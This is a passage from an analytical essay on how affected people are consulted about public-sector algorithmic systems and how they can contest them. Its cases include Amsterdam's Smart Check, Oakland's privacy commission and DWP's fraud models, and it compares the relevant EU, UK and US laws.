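Pandey and Saxena conclude that the county's categories filtered out this objection to the use of poverty. But their evidence that families objected comes from separate research workshops. If families didn't attend the county's meetings, perhaps nobody raised the objection there. In that case, the county would have excluded it through its choice of whom to invite, and fuller records of the meetings would not have captured it.

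Detroit residents attended the September 2020 meeting where the city council voted to extend the police's facial recognition contract. Under that contract, signed in 2017 without public input or the council's approval, the police had added facial recognition to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. The organiser Tawana Petty told the meeting that the police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilman James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime want every tool that might bring justice.

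Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated Petty's charge of racial injustice as one preference among several. That may be true, but the record includes her words, and Tate gave a reason for disagreeing with them. Pandey and Saxena's source for the meeting is a news report by the radio station WDET, which can't show what the city's own minutes included or left out.

Campaigners then won an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. It has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define. After years of campaigning, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena see this exhaustion as a harm separate from anything the cameras do. Her statement makes that plausible but can't show how many people feel the same.

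### Why Oakland was partly different

Oakland set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents organised against a planned surveillance centre. Under a later ordinance, the city council must consider the commission's recommendation before it approves surveillance technology. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. The city therefore can't lawfully buy the technology without consultation, which was not a legal condition in Allegheny County.

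Pandey and Saxena attribute the difference to four conditions:

- the law lets the city refuse a technology, and did so before any particular proposal arrived
- the commission is independent of the police
- the agency has to justify the technology
- the agency has to report on it every year

However, only elected councillors can refuse. The commission makes recommendations and depends on the police for information. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had withheld documents the commission requested, and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue them.

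Documents alone can't prove that the legibility trap determined what happened in these cities, because officials may carefully consider objections they never record, or ignore ones they record at length. Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases for contrast, so the cases don't show how often refusals disappear. Oakland is also only one city, so it can't show which of its four conditions mattered most. Researchers could test the claim more directly by comparing recordings of meetings with the official summaries and asking participants what was missing.

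In Amsterdam, city staff recorded that the Participation Council wanted the project stopped, but the city carried on anyway. An accurate record can help people outside the agency challenge a decision, but this case suggests that it doesn't give the people consulted any power over it.

### How much power people usually get

Sherry Arnstein distinguished being heard from having power in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which grew out of disputes over American urban renewal. Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, where officials use meetings to win people over or to treat their views as the problem. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, where people receive information or give advice, but officials decide. People share or hold the power to decide only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

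Amsterdam's Participation Council fits the "placation" rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, because its members had a right to advise but officials decided whether to follow the advice. Oakland's commission comes somewhat closer to "partnership" because the city must consult it. Allegheny's families don't seem to fit any rung.

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research articles on AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them help shape the system's purpose or scope, and only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features or thresholds. Project leaders usually chose the participants. Some projects used stand-ins, such as educators who played the part of children. Others trained software on people's preferences and let it vote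 for them. One researcher who tried this found that many participants' priorities had changed by the end of the process.

None of the 80 projects let people rule out AI. This is partly because of how Delgado and colleagues chose the articles. A team whose participants persuaded it to abandon AI might never have published an article about designing an AI system. The review covers research projects, so it can't show what happens in government agencies.

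Commercial developers seem to involve affected people even less often. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI. Of these, 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved such people, so at most about a third of those who said their system affected non-users had involved any. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Most respondents came from a paid research panel and described their own work, so the exact percentages may not apply to the industry.

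The timing of this involvement also limited what people could change. Developers most often asked outsiders to test a prototype or its usability, after somebody else had settled the system's purpose. One of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

### Whether consultation is worth having

Official guidance makes a strong case for consultation. Kallina and colleagues analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations said that involving people can rebalance decision-making power, and 26 said that it improves understanding of where and how a system will operate. Twenty-two said that affected people help to anticipate risks. Amsterdam's experience provides some support for this, because officials there removed variables after recipients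 objected to them.

Critics of consultation argue that an agency can adopt these improvements, ignore the larger objection, and then cite the meetings as evidence of public support. Delgado and colleagues accept that participation can be worse than none, for example when it uses up people's time for the agency's benefit or displaces a more serious discussion. The risk was real in Amsterdam, where the city could truthfully say it had consulted recipients and changed the model in response. But without the consultation, the city might have kept age in the model, and reporters would have had no dated letter to compare with its later claims.

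Officials could have put the Participation Council's advice to the elected council in March 2022 and asked for a vote on the pilot, without giving welfare recipients a veto. Other residents pay for benefits and have an interest in preventing fraud, and Delgado and colleagues don't think that affected people should control every project. When the elected council heard about the pilot a year later, Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, thought it was merely "being informed". Councillors might still have approved the pilot in an earlier vote, but they would have had to give their reasons.

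Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publish any demands that a system not be deployed, pay for independent review by the community, and make continued use depend on an annual check. The funding matters because volunteers can't easily examine a model on their own.

The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city ordinance that created its successor, adopts some of these ideas. The new council has six to twelve members, and the city must give it timely information, help it understand policy questions and expressly consider advice that arrives on time. But the city executive appoints the members and doesn't have to publish a reply to their advice. The council has six weeks to respond when the executive asks for advice, with one possible extension of up to four weeks, and the executive can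 ignore advice that arrives later. The old council spent several months and three meetings on Smart Check. The ordinance also bars the old council's former members from joining the new one. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes the people who had learned how to question a risk score.

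## What the law lets affected people find out, contest and report

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check because officials had described the system to the council's members. Few people subject to such systems are briefed in this way. A claimant who doesn't know that software selected her for a check can report a confusing letter or a missed payment, but she has no reason to mention the software.

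In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) distinguish the duties an agency owes its superiors from the rights an affected person can invoke. They ask of any rule on AI who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the decision. A public list of an agency's software may show who is affected and what harm officials track, but a claimant also needs to know where to complain and who can correct the decision.

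A study of North Carolina drew on interviews with nine members of the state's AI council and 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but the document containing that instruction disclaims any enforceable right. An agency that fails to notify someone breaks an internal instruction, but that person can't enforce it.

### What the European laws cover

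The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps decide who qualifies for public benefits, manages workers, monitors students during tests or estimates whether a person will commit a crime. Gaikwad and colleagues note that an amending regulation has deferred these duties to 2 December 2027.

Some of the systems that have caused the most trouble would probably fall outside these duties even then. The Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, which seems to exclude Robodebt's averaging and HMRC's travel match. Forecasts of where crime will happen aren't on the high-risk list, although scores for individuals are. Since February 2025 the Act has banned predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A score that also uses the person's criminal record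 may not be covered by the ban.

The Platform Work Directive covers delivery, ride-hailing and other work organised through apps. Most of its rules on software protect self-employed people as well as employees, according to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). But a directive requires governments to pass laws, and until a country does so, a courier there generally can't enforce it against a private company.

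EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the platform work directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to the Hungarian news site 444. About ten other countries had finished public consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that hadn't published a draft law. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late. Some governments may be waiting anyway, because employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the platform work directive.

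### Notice

Under the AI Act, an employer will have to tell workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system on them. Other deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A claimant will then know that the system exists, but not how it judged her. Police can tell people less, because EU law lets countries delay or withhold information that could harm an investigation. Police systems also go into a non-public part of the EU's AI register.

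The Platform Work Directive requires more detail. A platform must explain in writing what data its systems collect, which decisions they support, which factors count and how those factors affect the result. Workers get this explanation when they start, before any significant change and whenever they ask. Once France has passed a law implementing the directive, a Paris courier who suspects he is offered less work because he refuses jobs could ask whether refusals count, but he would still need other couriers' records to check the answer.

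American federal agencies have had to list their AI systems since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum also required them to notify people, let them opt out, and offer human review and appeals. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, appeals and human oversight, but dropped the requirements to notify people and let them opt out. People may therefore be able to appeal a decision but never learn that software played a part in it. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its AI law in May 2026 with one that will entitle consumers to notice, correction and human review from January 2027, though only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

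In Britain, DWP relies on general notices. In January 2025 an MP asked whether DWP had told claimants that it uses machine learning to flag cases for further checks. In an answer published by UK Parliament, the minister pointed to the department's Personal Information Charter, which describes how it uses people's data. Claimants who read the charter can learn that DWP uses machine learning, but not whether a model flagged their own claim.

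### DWP's confidential criteria

This matters more now that DWP is testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. The department's most senior official, Sarah Healey, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. DWP told IBTimes UK that staff would make every decision on the selected claims, but that some of the model's criteria had to stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

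The department won't publish its full list of indicators for bank checks either. Besides savings above £16,000, the only shared indicator Flanagan mentions is more than four weeks apparently spent abroad by someone on Pension Credit, which supports pensioners on low incomes. Publishing the savings indicator reveals little, because it is also the eligibility limit. A model's criteria could be more useful to a fraudster, who could, for example, keep his old bank account if he knew the model relied heavily on recent changes of account.

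The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that claimants often don't understand why DWP is reviewing them. It points out that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and those from abroad, and that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. It wants DWP to better explain the reasons for a review, demand fewer documents and review nobody more than once a year, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. Jed Meers, who speaks for the group, also co-wrote the first empirical study of the reviews, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026). The researchers interviewed 22 reviewed claimants and questioned whether the scheme can stay fair as it grows.

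DWP could meet much of this objection without revealing how the model works. It could tell a claimant that software selected her and that DWP wants to check her rent, without saying how heavily rent counts towards the score. It could also publish figures like those the MP Ben Spencer requested, showing how often the model's selections turn up errors in different groups. Those figures would hardly help anyone avoid selection.

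The case for hiding the exact features is stronger, but secrecy also prevents claimants from pointing out a bad feature, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did with age. DWP could test how much harm disclosure does by publishing one criterion and seeing whether the model begins to miss more of the errors that random checks find. Random checks suit this test because nobody can avoid them by studying the model.

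Outsiders have sometimes obtained such information anyway. Anyone can make a freedom of information request in Britain, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used one to get DWP's internal February 2024 analysis of the advances model. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed significant disparities by disability and marital status as well as by age and nationality.

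### Explanation

The AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system, the decision seriously affects her, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless another law makes an exception. This right doesn't appear to be among the postponed duties, but it may be of little use before December 2027 because it covers only high-risk systems.

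The directive gives gig workers a broader right. They can ask about any decision an automated system made or supported, and the platform must give them a named contact. A platform that suspends an account or refuses a payment must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam had to go to court to learn more about why it had deactivated their accounts.

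An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit score. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to understand how the procedure had used her data, and that giving her a formula wouldn't be enough. If the scoring company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see. The same approach could work for fraud criteria, although a regulator reading them in private may miss what a claimant would notice.

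Staff also can't explain a decision unless they know the reasons for it. DWP doesn't tell caseworkers which requests the advances model sent them, so when a claimant phones, her caseworker can't tell her that a model was involved.

### Human review

EU and British data protection laws give people a right to human intervention when software alone makes a significant decision about them. This right doesn't help a claimant whom a model selects for review, because a member of staff decides her claim.

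She can appeal if DWP then reduces or stops her benefit, but the appeal is about her entitlement, not her selection for review. If the review finds nothing wrong, she has no adverse decision to appeal. The Administrative Fairness Lab says DWP re-examines more than a million Universal Credit awards a year. If 79% are correct, around 800,000 reviews a year end with nothing to appeal, and appeals will provide almost no evidence of whether the model chooses badly.

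North Carolina has a similar gap. A benefits claimant there can read her case file and appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing and the courts. But Gaikwad and colleagues point out that she has little reason to question AI's role if nobody has told her about it. In its July 2026 plan, the state promises that a person will make the final decision on benefits. This keeps staff involved but gives claimants no new way to complain.

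The Platform Work Directive goes further by requiring a human to decide whether to suspend or dismiss a worker. According to the Legal 500, platforms must also employ enough competent staff with the authority to override the software, and must not punish them for using that authority. Without this protection, a reviewer who fears for her job may approve whatever the software recommends.

### Complaints and patterns

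People can use these routes to challenge a decision or report a problem:

| Route | Who can use it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act complaint to a national regulator | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including campaign groups | The regulator takes it into account in its inspections |
| Review under the Platform Work Directive | The worker concerned | A written reply within two weeks; if the platform breached her rights, a remedy within two more weeks or compensation |
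| Colorado's new law | Consumers, who depend on the attorney general to enforce it | No right to sue the company under this law |
| North Carolina's planned feedback scheme, due in December 2026 | The public | Nothing binding |
| British benefit appeal | The claimant | A decision on her own claim |

Most of these routes handle one case at a time. The AI Act's complaint route is open to groups that have noticed a pattern, but it doesn't guarantee them an answer. Once the rules on serious incidents apply, developers of high-risk systems must report them, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. However, if an incident consists of many separate refusals, somebody has to recognise that they are connected before it can be reported.

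Of these laws, the Platform Work Directive comes closest to requiring action on a pattern. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must fix the system or stop using it. Because the platform runs the evaluation, representatives would need their own records to challenge a favourable result.

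In Britain, reporting a concern can lead to an examination, as it did when the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) took up concerns about DWP's advances model. The IMA couldn't publish the details it discussed with DWP because they were classified. The people who had raised the concerns learned that the IMA had closed the matter, but they couldn't check its reasons.

Gaikwad and colleagues suggest linking complaints to public lists of AI systems through a shared reference number. If 40 local offices each receive three complaints about one model in a year, no office will see much of a pattern, but a joint record would show 120 complaints. For this to work, the list would have to name the right systems, and letters to claimants would have to include the number. The total would still leave out everyone who hadn't complained.

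### Collective consultation

Under the Platform Work Directive, platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change an automated system. The representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. Platforms must also ask workers and their representatives for their views when assessing the risks to personal data, and give the representatives the assessment. Amsterdam's welfare recipients had no right to a paid expert when they questioned Smart Check.

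Platforms must also provide private channels through which workers can contact each other and their representatives, and may not monitor those channels. This could help couriers compare their pay. Where workers have no representatives, the platform need only inform them directly, so the right helps workers most where they have already organised.

The AI Act requires less consultation. Before using most high-risk systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. They must describe whom the system is likely to affect, the harms it could cause, who will oversee it, and how they will handle complaints, then notify the regulator of the results. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups, but its binding text doesn't require it. The public register will include summaries of these assessments,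 except for police and migration systems.

When governments choose whom to consult, they may leave out the people with the most at stake. One member of North Carolina's council said it had "no community voices, no activists" and no young people. Another reported hearing more from a software vendor than from constituents. Gaikwad and colleagues didn't interview residents either, so their study can't show which problems the council missed.

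DWP publishes progress figures on its case reviews and, in *Targeted Case Review Management Information*, invites the public to "critique it freely". Claimants can comment on what the department has chosen to release, but unlike the gig workers, they have no right to see a new system before it is introduced and bring an expert to question it.
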